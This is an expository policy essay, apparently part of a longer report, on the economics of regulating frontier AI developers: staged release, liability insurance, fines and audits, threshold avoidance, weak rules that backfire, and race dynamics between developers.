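Even a developer that can pay for any harm it causes will take too little care if it underestimates the danger. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2026 preprint by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, examines what a regulator should do about this. In its model, a single developer has already designed an AI product and can sell it for two periods to a population of identical households. The harm to outsiders is proportional to the number of users, and the developer bears little or none of it. Nobody knows how harmful the product is. The developer is at least as optimistic about this as the regulator, which can't observe the developer's beliefs. A limited release in the first period may reveal the harm, and is more likely to do so the more users it has. Both sides see the results, and the developer can still withdraw the product in the second period.

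A small version of the model, with invented figures, shows why the policies differ. A million people could use a product worth $100 per period to each of them, and the developer charges the full $100. Each user causes $20 of harm to other people if the product is sound, but $300 if it has a hidden flaw. The regulator puts the chance of a flaw at 50 percent and so expects $160 of harm per user. The developer puts it at 10 percent and expects $48. The probability that a trial reveals whether the product is flawed is the square root of the share of the population that takes part, so a trial on a quarter of the population succeeds half the time.

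If the developer has to pay for harm after it happens, it expects to pay $48 for every $100 of sales, so it releases the product to everyone immediately. The regulator estimates that this costs society $60 million in the first period. If there is a flaw, the developer then discovers it and withdraws the product.

A tax of $160 per user, equal to the harm the regulator expects, prevents the immediate full release. The developer now loses $60 on each user in a trial, but it may accept that loss to find out whether the product is sound. A sound product is worth $80 million to society in the second period, after subtracting the harm. Let $n$ be the number of people in the trial, in millions. In millions of dollars, the regulator and the developer want to maximise

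$$-60n + 40\sqrt{n} \quad \text{and} \quad -60n + 72\sqrt{n}$$

respectively. The regulator multiplies the $80 million by a 50 percent chance that the product is sound, and the developer by 90 percent. The regulator would therefore choose a trial of about 111,000 people, while the developer, which is more confident of good news, chooses 360,000.

The regulator could get this developer to choose the right number by raising the tax to $208 per user. But at that rate, a developer that agreed with the regulator about the risk would test the product on only 34,000 people. The regulator would need to know each developer's beliefs to set the right tax, and it can't rely on developers to report them honestly. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that the correct tax is higher for more optimistic developers, so all of them have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic.

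They propose releasing the product in two stages. The regulator limits the first period to 111,000 users, then uses the results to approve the product or order its withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs, because any developer at least as optimistic as the regulator will want to sell to as many people as the limit allows. The next table compares the policies over both periods. If a trial provides no information, the regulator still expects too much harm, and the product stays off the market under the last two policies.

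| Policy | Users in the first period | Net benefit if a flaw is 50% likely | Net benefit if a flaw is 10% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | –$120 million | $104 million |
| Developer pays for harm done | 1,000,000 | –$20 million | $124 million |
| Tax on the harm the regulator expects | 360,000 | $2.4 million | $62 million |
| Limited trial, then approval or withdrawal | 111,000 | $6.7 million | $30 million |

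The two-stage release is the best of the four if the regulator is right about the flaw and the worst if the developer is right. Guerreiro and colleagues find that the policy reaches the social optimum, but they measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs. Whether to adopt the policy depends on whether regulators judge the risk better than developers do. Developers profit from underestimating the danger, which is a reason to distrust them. But officials can also err, especially if the public blames them for disasters and never hears about the useful products they delayed.

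The two-stage policy also works when developers can't pay. In an extension where everyone agrees about the risk but a developer never pays more than its revenue in a period, liability fails in both periods. A tax on expected harm gets only the second period right, while a limited release followed by approval or withdrawal still reaches the optimum.

Its weakest assumption, for catastrophic risk, is that harm rises in proportion to the number of users, so that a trial on 1 percent of the population does 1 percent of the harm. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but one malicious user could cause a catastrophe with a model that can help make a biological weapon. The policy also depends on being able to undo the release. When a release is irreversible, as when a developer publishes a model's weights, the best policy in the paper's model is to allow it or forbid it. Where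 a release can be undone, developers may start with a limited one even if no regulator requires it. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, meant to reveal risks before a wider release.

An earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) favoured a different policy. It assumed that everybody agreed about the risk and that the developer also chose how novel to make its product, with more novel products being more uncertain. Approval alone was not enough, because it left the developer with a reason to design something too risky. Mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the optimum, even when the developer couldn't pay for all the harm. If the developer could pay in full, liability alone solved the problem.

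The 2026 version reaches a different conclusion because it adds disagreement and starts with a product that already exists. Real developers choose how risky their designs are and also disagree with regulators, so governing them may require both approval and liability. Approval could prevent an overconfident company from releasing a product too early, and liability could discourage it from designing a reckless one. Guerreiro and colleagues themselves expect liability to work well where developers know much more than regulators, disagreement is limited and courts can enforce payment.

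### Insurance priced by risk

An insurer makes its own estimate of the risk and loses money if the estimate is too low. If the law required the $1 billion developer to insure against the full $100 billion of harm, an insurer that put the annual chance of disaster at 1 percent would have to charge at least $1 billion a year to cover its expected losses. Halving the risk would lower that premium by $500 million, provided the insurer could see that the risk had fallen. This would affect the developer in the same way as an accurate tax, but the government wouldn't have to work out the rate.

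Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes rules for frontier AI based on those for nuclear power. Developers would be strictly liable for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, and victims could claim only from them. The law would cap their liability and require them to insure against it.

A liability cap set well above a developer's assets and backed by insurance increases the amount at stake, because bankruptcy would otherwise limit what the developer pays. If the cap in the example were $20 billion, the premium would be about $200 million, and halving the risk would save the developer $100 million, which is exactly what the work costs. Any higher cap would make the work profitable. Trout doubts that raising a cap far above about $200 billion would lead to more care, because developers would probably respond by doing less business.

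The nuclear industry shows how insurers can influence safety. A single organisation, American Nuclear Insurers, provides the third-party liability cover for American nuclear plants. Its specialist engineers regularly inspect the plants, and it shares their reports and recommendations with the owners. The owners also have a mutual insurer, which they own themselves. It requires them to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which carries out its own inspections and spreads good practice. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

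Insurers don't always watch their clients this closely. A car insurer can set its prices from millions of past accidents, but nuclear accidents are so rare that an insurer has to study what might cause one and find out how each plant is run. Competition can also discourage safety work, because rivals may use an insurer's research or advice for free. Insurers would almost certainly have to pool their money to cover an AI catastrophe. Trout argues that this would remove the competition and give them good reason to monitor developers, fund research and press for stricter rules.

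Insurance also creates a moral hazard, which means that a company has less reason to prevent losses that someone else will pay for. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, discusses when insurers can overcome it. They can leave the client to pay part of each loss, charge careless clients more, inspect them, or refuse claims after gross negligence. But some insurers have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking that protects a client in court without making anyone safer. Trout expects insurance to reduce harm most for catastrophes that affect outsiders. The best arrangement for AI would be a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, that covered a few large developers for such risks. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.)

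Trout thinks this arrangement is unlikely to develop without a legal mandate. The developer in the example has a 1 percent chance of losing $1 billion, so protecting its own assets is worth about $10 million a year to it, and it would never choose to pay $1 billion for cover that mostly benefits strangers. A mandate also affects developers that don't believe in the danger. The fastest-growing companies may be the ones that most underestimate the risk, and a premium turns a distant loss they ignore into a bill they have to pay this year. To be effective, the mandate should prevent developers from relying entirely on captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure.

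Nuclear power is an imperfect guide, though. A reactor runs for decades with nearly the same design, while a developer may replace its leading model several times between two annual inspections. A reactor accident affects one region, but a flaw in a popular model could lead to claims from thousands of businesses in many countries on the same day. Nuclear insurers also work alongside a powerful federal regulator, so the industry's record doesn't show how much insurance achieved by itself. Trout recognises that the constant threat of regulation helped, and presents insurance as an addition to it.

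Insurers may not want the business either. Guerreiro and colleagues cite recent efforts by major insurers to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies as a sign of uncertainty and disagreement about the risks. Ordinary corporate policies are very different from catastrophe cover for a frontier developer, but insurers that want to avoid the smaller risk seem unlikely to want the larger one. If nobody offered the required cover, a mandate would amount to a ban. The government could prevent this by promising to pay the largest losses, as it does for nuclear accidents and terrorism. Officials would then have to decide what to charge for the promise, which brings back the problem of estimating the risk. No insurance can compensate anyone for human extinction, so that risk needs rules that apply beforehand.

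### Fees, fines and audits

The frontier laws in New York, California and Illinois don't charge developers for expected harm. But the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does make large developers pay "pro rata shares" of the state's costs in administering it. From 1 January 2027, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share. The Act doesn't specify how to calculate the shares. If the supervising office cost $10 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $2 million, however dangerous its models were. The fee is useful mainly because it gives the office an income and spares taxpayers the cost.

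The Act's fines are small compared with what safety can cost. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one if a large developer fails to publish or report what the Act requires, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, or doesn't follow its own safety framework. Developers that don't file the disclosure statement can owe another $1,000 a day. If a company saved $100 million by ignoring its framework, the maximum fine for a repeat violation would leave it $97 million better off. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine. The Act also gives victims no new right to sue.

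New York is already preparing to enforce the law. The registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit a week later. A new research centre at Binghamton University will test advanced systems and help the state review developers' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. This could give officials evidence that doesn't depend on the companies. However, DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that the law could be a prime target for the federal campaign against state AI laws.

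The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines because it links them to turnover. The maximum is 7 percent of a large company's worldwide turnover for a banned practice and 3 percent for most other breaches. A developer with a turnover of $30 billion could owe $900 million for breaking the rules on frontier models, 300 times New York's limit for a repeat violation. Like the revenue triggers in the state laws, such a fine depends on the company's size, not the danger of its models.

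Even a $900 million fine may not be enough if the regulator rarely discovers violations. If a breach saves $100 million and has a one in ten chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $1 billion to make obeying the law cheaper. Audits like those Illinois will require can help by raising the chance of discovery. If auditors found half of all such breaches, a fine of just over $200 million would be enough.

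The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. Each company is to have an internal team that checks whether its internal controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again, and an independent board committee that makes sure the company fixes any problems.

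The accord creates no new legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, though the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. An auditor that a company chooses, and presumably pays, may hesitate to criticise a client it hopes to keep. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so a regulator or insurer that wanted to estimate the risk from their findings would probably have to ask the company for them.

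## Whether high safety costs make developers less careful

A developer could respond to an expensive safety rule as intended, or it could do less safety work, keep its model just outside the rule's scope, avoid tests that might bring new duties, move safety staff to paperwork, or leave the work to another company. Nearly all the evidence for these responses comes from economic models and other industries rather than from AI developers. It suggests that what triggers the cost matters more than its size.

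### When care costs more

People usually buy less of something when its price rises, and safety is probably no exception. Take Gordon and Loeb's formula again, with an expected harm of $100 million and a price $p$ for each unit of safety work. The developer minimises

$$pz + \frac{100}{1+z},$$

so its best amount of work is $z = \sqrt{100/p} - 1$. At a price of $1 million a unit, it buys nine units and leaves $10 million of harm. At $4 million a unit it buys only four and leaves $20 million. Its spending rises from $9 million to $16 million, so anyone who looked only at the budget would think the developer had become more careful.

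Tsoy's model of everyday errors gives a similar result. If safety is easy to learn ($\beta = 1$), doubling the price of safety examples reduces the number companies want by 29 percent. If safety is hard to learn ($\beta = 0.1$), the number falls by 47 percent.

But most legal duties don't make precautions more expensive. A developer that pays $5 million a year to file reports pays it however careful it is, so any precaution worth buying before the law is still worth buying afterwards. The exception is a company short of cash, which might otherwise have spent the money on safety engineers. A law that requires a certain level of care also limits how far developers can cut back on it, at least if they obey the law and stay in business.

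High safety costs are more likely to make developers less careful when a rule makes each improvement more expensive. Suppose a developer needs approval for every change to its safeguards, and each approval costs $200,000. The developer will skip any change worth less than that to it, even if the change itself costs almost nothing to make. A regulator might impose such a rule to stop developers from weakening their safeguards, but the rule could also leave those safeguards out of date.

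### Staying below a threshold

California's extra duties for large frontier developers start at $500 million of revenue. If these duties cost $5 million a year, a company with sales of $495 million would lose $3 million by selling another $10 million of services at a profit of $2 million. It might delay those sales until the next year, but a company that expects $2 billion of revenue would have no reason to, because it would pass the threshold anyway.

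There is good evidence of this behaviour outside AI. French labour law adds a series of duties when a firm reaches 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50. (Some of the difference may come from how firms report their staff.)

Companies can also change what they make. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, discuss "avoision", behaviour that complies with the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that didn't legally count as genetically modified. Chrysler designed one of its 2001 models to qualify as a light truck, which faced looser American environmental rules. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific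 research.

Yew and colleagues apply the idea to the EU's AI Act. A developer could keep its system off the EU market, claim an exemption meant for open-source or research projects, or add a person to make the system seem less autonomous. For example, the applicant screener from earlier might only recommend rejections and have a recruiter click to confirm each one. The provider could then argue that the program has no real autonomy and so isn't an AI system under the Act. Older applicants would be no better off if the recruiter confirmed nearly every rejection without reading it.

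These are possibilities, and there was little documentation of anyone avoiding the Act this way when Yew and colleagues wrote. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) has since examined more than five million records on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, and found just over 1,500 that mentioned the Act. Some developers wrote that it didn't apply because their model wasn't general-purpose, but many of them may be right, so their statements aren't evidence of avoidance.

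Developers have more ways to avoid compute thresholds. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four methods, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for reaching frontier capabilities with less training compute than the threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or let the model use more compute when it answers. In an example of the last method from *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations performs like one trained with $10^{27}$ when it uses 10,000 times the usual compute to answer. The EU's threshold is $10^{25}$. According to *Beyond Training*, no existing threshold regime imposes a duty based on the compute a model uses to answer.

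*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) warns that developers could use such techniques to escape the duties. It would be hard to prove that a developer had done so, because the techniques also save money and improve products. If an ordinary answer costs a tenth of a cent, a very long one that uses 10,000 times the compute costs $10, which is too much for most customers but not for a company using the model in its own research.

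Developers could also stay under a threshold by splitting a project. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a business that modifies a model takes on the EU's systemic-risk duties if the modification uses more than a third of $10^{25}$ operations. Two companies that each added $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations would both be under that limit, but one company doing all the work would be well over it. Regulators could presumably combine the two totals if the companies were connected. The EU's AI Office assumed that no modification had yet been large enough for the rule to apply.

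A developer that trains a weaker model to stay below a threshold and avoid the duties also reduces the danger, which is the purpose of the law. Staying below the threshold is harmful when a developer changes what the regulator measures without reducing the danger, as the seed producers did.

### Not testing

Testing can be a bad investment for a developer if a bad result brings expensive duties. Suppose a test costs $1 million, the chance of a bad result is 20 percent, and the duties that would follow cost $50 million. Looking then has an expected cost of

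$$1 + 0.2 \times 50 = 11$$

million dollars, and not looking costs nothing. The test itself is less than a tenth of the total, so making it free would hardly help.

The developer has its own reasons to find a dangerous flaw, but it can still lose money by testing for one. Suppose a flawed system would do $400 million of harm, of which $20 million would fall on the developer, and the duties would prevent all of the harm. Testing saves the developer $4 million on average but costs it $11 million, including the duties, so it loses $7 million. Society as a whole gains $69 million, because testing prevents an average of $80 million of harm and costs $11 million.

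The law can also make ignorance more attractive. If a developer releases a model that did badly on a safety test and someone is hurt, the test result may be strong evidence of negligence. A developer that never ran the test can say it didn't know about the danger, though a court might decide that it should have.

A developer may also test without trying very hard. It could ask the dangerous questions clumsily, give the model little time to answer, or stop after the first refusal. It would still have complied on paper, and a regulator without access to the model would find it hard to tell whether the model passed because it was safe or because the test was weak.

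Nobody knows how often AI developers skip tests that could bring them extra work, partly because a skipped test leaves no record. The largest companies do run such tests. For instance, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when it merely couldn't rule out a dangerous ability. But Anthropic was following a rule it wrote itself, and its reputation depends partly on following it. A less well-known company facing a legal duty costing $50 million could behave differently.

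### Paperwork in place of safety work

In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage describes how compliance could make things worse at companies that can easily afford it. The code describes how developers can meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. If its requirements don't match the real risks, he writes, they could give safety "a bad name within companies" and distract employees and governments from more pressing problems. He says he isn't predicting this, and he expected later drafts to improve.

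His point is about attention more than money. Suppose a developer has 20 safety researchers and new reporting duties take up a quarter of their time. The developer loses five people's worth of safety work. It could avoid this by hiring five people to write the reports, at perhaps $1 million a year, which a frontier developer can easily afford. However, the researchers may be the only people who know what the reports have to describe. A firm with two engineers has less choice, because the same person has to fill in the forms and fix the faults.

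The loss may be smaller than a quarter even if the company hires nobody, because the researchers would presumably drop their least useful projects first. Some paperwork can also improve safety, since someone who has to write down how a system could fail, and what would happen then, may notice a fault the team had missed. The most harmful reports take a long time, teach the writer nothing and go unread.

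Brundage's argument is an informed opinion, and the effect would be hard to measure. A researcher would need to know how a safety team spent its time before and after a law took effect, and what the team would have achieved without the law.

### Leaving safety to another company

Many AI products pass through several companies, and each may hope that another will do the safety work. *Studying AI Act Mentions* found that some developers on Hugging Face said in their model descriptions that downstream users were responsible for compliance. That can be reasonable when only the user knows what the model is for, but a rule can also encourage a company to do less safety work than it would have done without regulation.

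Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show how in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In their analysis, one company makes a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a particular use. The first company chooses how safe to make the model, and the second can then make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies split the revenue in proportions they agreed on beforehand.

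For a simple case, let $a$ be the level of safety the maker reaches and $s$ the final level. The companies split the revenue equally, and the split stays fixed. The maker and the adapter earn

$$s - \tfrac{1}{2}a^2 \quad \text{and} \quad s - \tfrac{1}{2}(s-a)^2$$

respectively. Each extra unit of safety costs a company more than the one before. The adapter does best to add exactly one unit to whatever it receives, so $s = a + 1$. The maker knows this and chooses $a = 1$, which gives a final level of 2.

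Now suppose the law requires the adapter's product to reach a safety level of 1.6, below its current level of 2. If the maker does no safety work, the adapter has to do all the work to reach 1.6. That costs the adapter 1.28 and leaves a profit of 0.32, which is still better than giving up the product. The maker then earns 1.6 without spending anything, up from 1.5, so it stops working on safety and the product's level falls from 2 to 1.6.

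| Minimum for the maker | Minimum for the adapter | Maker's level | Final level | Maker's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| None | 1.4 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| None | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| None | 2.2 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.19 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

In this example, a safety minimum for the adapter alone makes the product less safe if it is set between 1.5 and 2. A minimum below 1.5 is too low to tempt the maker to cut its own safety effort. A minimum above 2 makes the product safer than it would be with no minimum, but it takes the adapter's whole profit. Adding a minimum of 1 for the maker removes the problem.

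In the last row, stricter rules for both companies make the product twice as safe and raise both profits. The companies couldn't achieve this by promising each other to do more, because once the maker had raised safety to 2, the adapter would prefer to stop at 3, earning 2.5 and leaving the maker with 1. The law makes the promise binding, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

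They prove that some weak minimum safety level for the adapter lowers safety whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. They don't prove that the effect is large, and in their example, a minimum of 0.49 lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.49, a loss of 2 percent. When the maker gets a larger share, a wider range of minimums lowers safety, and the loss is greater.

Tsoy finds no such effect in a model where one supplier serves several competing companies. A legal minimum for safety never reduces total safety in this model, but a strict one lowers profits and could lead companies to refuse the technology or the supplier to leave the market.

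The models differ partly in how much it costs to make up for a careless supplier. Tsoy assumes that each additional safety example costs the same, so a company buys enough to reach a target level, however little the supplier has done. If the target is 2, the company adds 1 when the supplier provides 1, and 2 when the supplier provides nothing. A legal minimum of 1.6 has no effect, because the company would reach 2 anyway.

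The timing of payment also affects the incentive to invest in safety. In Tsoy's model, the supplier negotiates its fee after it has invested, so investing less would reduce the fee it could charge. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the maker has already secured its share by then and gets it even if it does nothing. Competition among the companies in Tsoy's model adds another reason to invest, since a company with fewer accidents has lower costs than its rivals.

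Tsoy's result also suggests that regulating the supplier may have limited effect. When the supplier does more safety work, the companies do less, and total safety stays at the target until the supplier's work alone exceeds it. A modest minimum for the supplier may therefore only shift work from the companies to the supplier.

Tsoy's assumptions seem reasonable for a travel agency that wants its chatbot to give correct advice about cancellations, since the agency can train the model on its own bookings. They fit dangerous abilities less well, and Tsoy's model leaves these out. An agency can't easily remove a model's knowledge of nerve agents, and its costs would probably rise steeply if it tried. For such abilities, the backfiring effect is a good reason to regulate the model's maker too, as the EU does. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have let American states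 regulate only the adapter.

### When cheap safety encourages more risk

Low safety costs might also make developers less careful. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which economists call risk compensation. He found that safety rules had saved some people inside cars, but that more pedestrian deaths had offset the gain.

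Later studies mostly support a weaker version of the claim. Clifford Winston, Vikram Maheshri and Fred Mannering found in 2006 that drivers with airbags and antilock brakes traded some of the extra safety for faster trips. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that seat belt laws had reduced deaths, and they found no significant evidence that belted drivers took more risks. So, depending on the device, people may offset part of a safety improvement by taking more risks, but usually not all of it.

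An AI developer has more room to compensate than a driver. If a new safeguard halves the harm from each use of a model, the developer may offer the model to more people or let it act with less supervision. Total harm stays the same if use doubles, and it rises by half if use triples. The extra use also brings benefits, so even an increase in harm could be worth accepting. An increase is more worrying when the benefits go to the developer and its customers while the harm falls on strangers, as it did on the pedestrians in Peltzman's study.

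Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that some safety measures could make an AI catastrophe worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher, so she will fall further, and it would be kinder to refuse. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

1. AI will have a serious safety failure at some point, such as an event that kills at least 10,000 people.
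2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time of its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't provide these safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't grow more dangerous over time.

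Suppose that without a certain safeguard, AI would first fail in two years and kill 10,000 people. With the safeguard, there would be a 99 percent chance that it never failed, but if it did fail, it would do so in six years and kill ten million. The safeguard would still raise the expected number of deaths tenfold, from 10,000 to 100,000.

Cappelen and colleagues consider the optimistic reply that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. They answer that safety depends on people and equipment that sometimes fail, and that near-perfect safety requires great precision, which destruction does not. Powerful AI might help with safety, but a brief period in which the danger was ahead of safety would be enough for a disaster.

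Others would focus on limiting the damage from a failure. Cappelen and colleagues think this approach faces the same obstacles and can also delay failure until AI is more powerful. They concede that some measures both make failure less likely and limit the damage, like handles fixed to a rock face, which help prevent a fall and give a falling climber something to grab.

Another reply is that later failures matter as well as the first. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should do so, even though the first attack to succeed will then be the one on the town. Cappelen and colleagues answer that nobody can be sure a later AI disaster is inevitable, and that a small early one might lead to better precautions.

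The argument seems to depend on that last possibility. If companies changed nothing after the failure that killed 10,000 people, the failure that killed ten million would still happen in the sixth year, and the safeguard would have saved 10,000 lives. Refusing the safeguard helps only if the early failure changes what people do more than the safeguard would have. That may happen, but it is a weak reason to let 10,000 people die.

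In the comments on the *AI Safety* post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, one reader wrote that the main safety measure people argue for is a pause, which is nothing like chalk because it stops the climb. Another thought the argument excellent but noted that developers seem to be rushing ahead without any promising way to align their systems. If they will go ahead without one, withholding it doesn't hold them back.

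The argument is strongest for safeguards that a developer needs before it can release a more dangerous system. A high cost is useful here because it slows the release. But it may also lead the developer to release the system without the safeguard, particularly if rivals are close behind.

### Rules that are harder to get around

A gradual threshold gives companies less reason to stay just below it. Instead of imposing duties that cost $5 million at $10^{26}$ operations, a law could raise the cost steadily from zero at that point to $5 million at twice as many operations. A developer that went 5 percent over would then have duties costing $250,000. Part of an audit isn't much use, but a regulator can require less frequent audits or fewer tests from developers just over the threshold. However, using more compute would add duties over a much wider range, and developers would find the law harder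 to follow.

Measuring more than one thing also helps. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests keeping the threshold of $10^{26}$ operations and adding a lower one, such as $10^{24}$, for models trained to make good use of extra compute when they answer. A law can discourage splitting by counting related companies together, as California already does with revenue.

To encourage testing, the law can impose the $50 million of duties on a developer unless a test shows that its system is safe. Not testing then costs $50 million, while testing still costs $11 million on average. The AI Act does something like this for models above its compute threshold. According to Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act Obligations on General Purpose AI Model Providers*, a provider can submit evidence that its model lacks the relevant capabilities, or that the model has them but poses no systemic risk. Applying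 such a rule to every AI system would force developers to pay for tests on thousands of harmless ones, so it makes sense to screen systems first with a cheap trigger like compute. The rule also gives developers a reason to prefer easy tests, so someone independent should run them.

Developers that report bad results need protection as well. American pilots can report their mistakes to a programme run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise those who promptly report an unintentional violation. An AI regulator could likewise waive the fine for a problem that a developer finds and reports, but it should still require the developer to fix it. If the fix is very expensive, the government could share the cost. In the earlier example, if the government paid $40 million of the $50 million fix, the developer's expected cost of looking would fall to $3 million, less than the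 $4 million it saves by finding the flaw.

Subsidies can also make it cheaper for developers to be careful. In Tsoy's model they raise both safety investment and profits, but taxpayers fund them. Reducing paperwork costs the public much less. *Studying AI Act Mentions* recommends automatic checks and templates on the platforms where developers already share their models, along with clearer guidance on whom the Act covers. A regulator could also drop any report that its staff don't use.

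Because of risk compensation, the law should limit total harm. If a law caps only the harm from each conversation, a developer can meet the cap and then triple the number of conversations. A cap on a system's expected annual harm, like the $1 million standard in the first example, would require better safeguards as use grew.

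## When one developer pays and its rivals do not

A developer loses less by meeting a cap on total harm if its rivals have to meet the same cap. If only one company has to test for longer or serve fewer customers, the others can use the time to overtake it. This matters far more for frontier models than for a spam filter, which needs only cheap safety work and can still find buyers if it arrives three months late. The abilities that make a frontier model dangerous, like writing software and working alone for hours, are also what customers pay for, so the systems that need the most safety work tend to offer the largest reward for arriving first. Some developers also expect their models to speed up their own research, which could turn a small lead into a large one.

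For these systems, the cost of safety therefore includes the business a developer may lose to a less careful rival. Most of that loss disappears if every rival has to pay for safety too.

### A race that a careless team can win

The best-known model of this problem is in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that was published in a journal in 2016. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. A team's score is $c - s$, so safety slows it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ measures the enmity between teams.

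Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by $\Delta$. The second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$, where $s$ is the leader's level. Winning that way is worth about $s - \Delta$ to it, while letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. It will stay behind as long as the second amount is at least as large, which means that the leader can afford a safety level of at most

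$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Either halving the enmity or doubling the lead lowers that chance to 40 percent.

More teams usually mean a smaller lead and more danger. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Knowledge can be harmful too. If the two teams knew nobody's capability, including their own, the chance would be 50 percent. (These figures assume that complete safety costs as much as the whole gap between the strongest and the weakest possible team, so they only illustrate the direction of each effect.)

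*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses this model to study a promise developers make in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI, which would make losing the race less bad. Suppose the winner has to donate half, and the teams value donated money at 80 percent of money they keep. Enmity then falls in effect from 1 to 0.56, and a leader with a lead of 0.3 raises its safety from 0.3 to 0.54. Bova and colleagues find that joining is more often in developers' interest when the race is more dangerous. But the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, and a company that had just won control of the most powerful technology in the world might refuse to pay.

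### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (working paper, November 2026) adds rivals to Gan's earlier single-developer model of a takeoff. Each of three developers chooses a fixed share of its compute to use for capability research. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the rest serves customers. At the end, one developer wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. Arriving early improves the odds, so a developer a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were tied. A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys the value of all three.

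The developers have to decide whether another month of delay is worth it. Gan measures the benefit by the fall in cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole takeoff. If a common rule slows all three developers equally, nobody's chance of winning changes, and the only cost is getting the money a month later, a loss of 0.25 percent in the model. The rule should therefore accept any extra month that lowers the hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points.

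A developer that slows down alone needs a much better reason. The other two carry on, so the danger falls by only about a third as much, and the developer's chance of winning falls as well. It accepts the month only if delay by all three would lower the hazard by at least

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi,$$

where $N$ is the number of developers, $r$ the monthly cost of waiting, $\pi$ the prize's share of the industry's value and $\kappa$ the strength of the contest, meaning how much a month's lead improves a developer's odds. With Gan's figures this is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or 8.3 percent after rounding, 33 times what the common rule requires.

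| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
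| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

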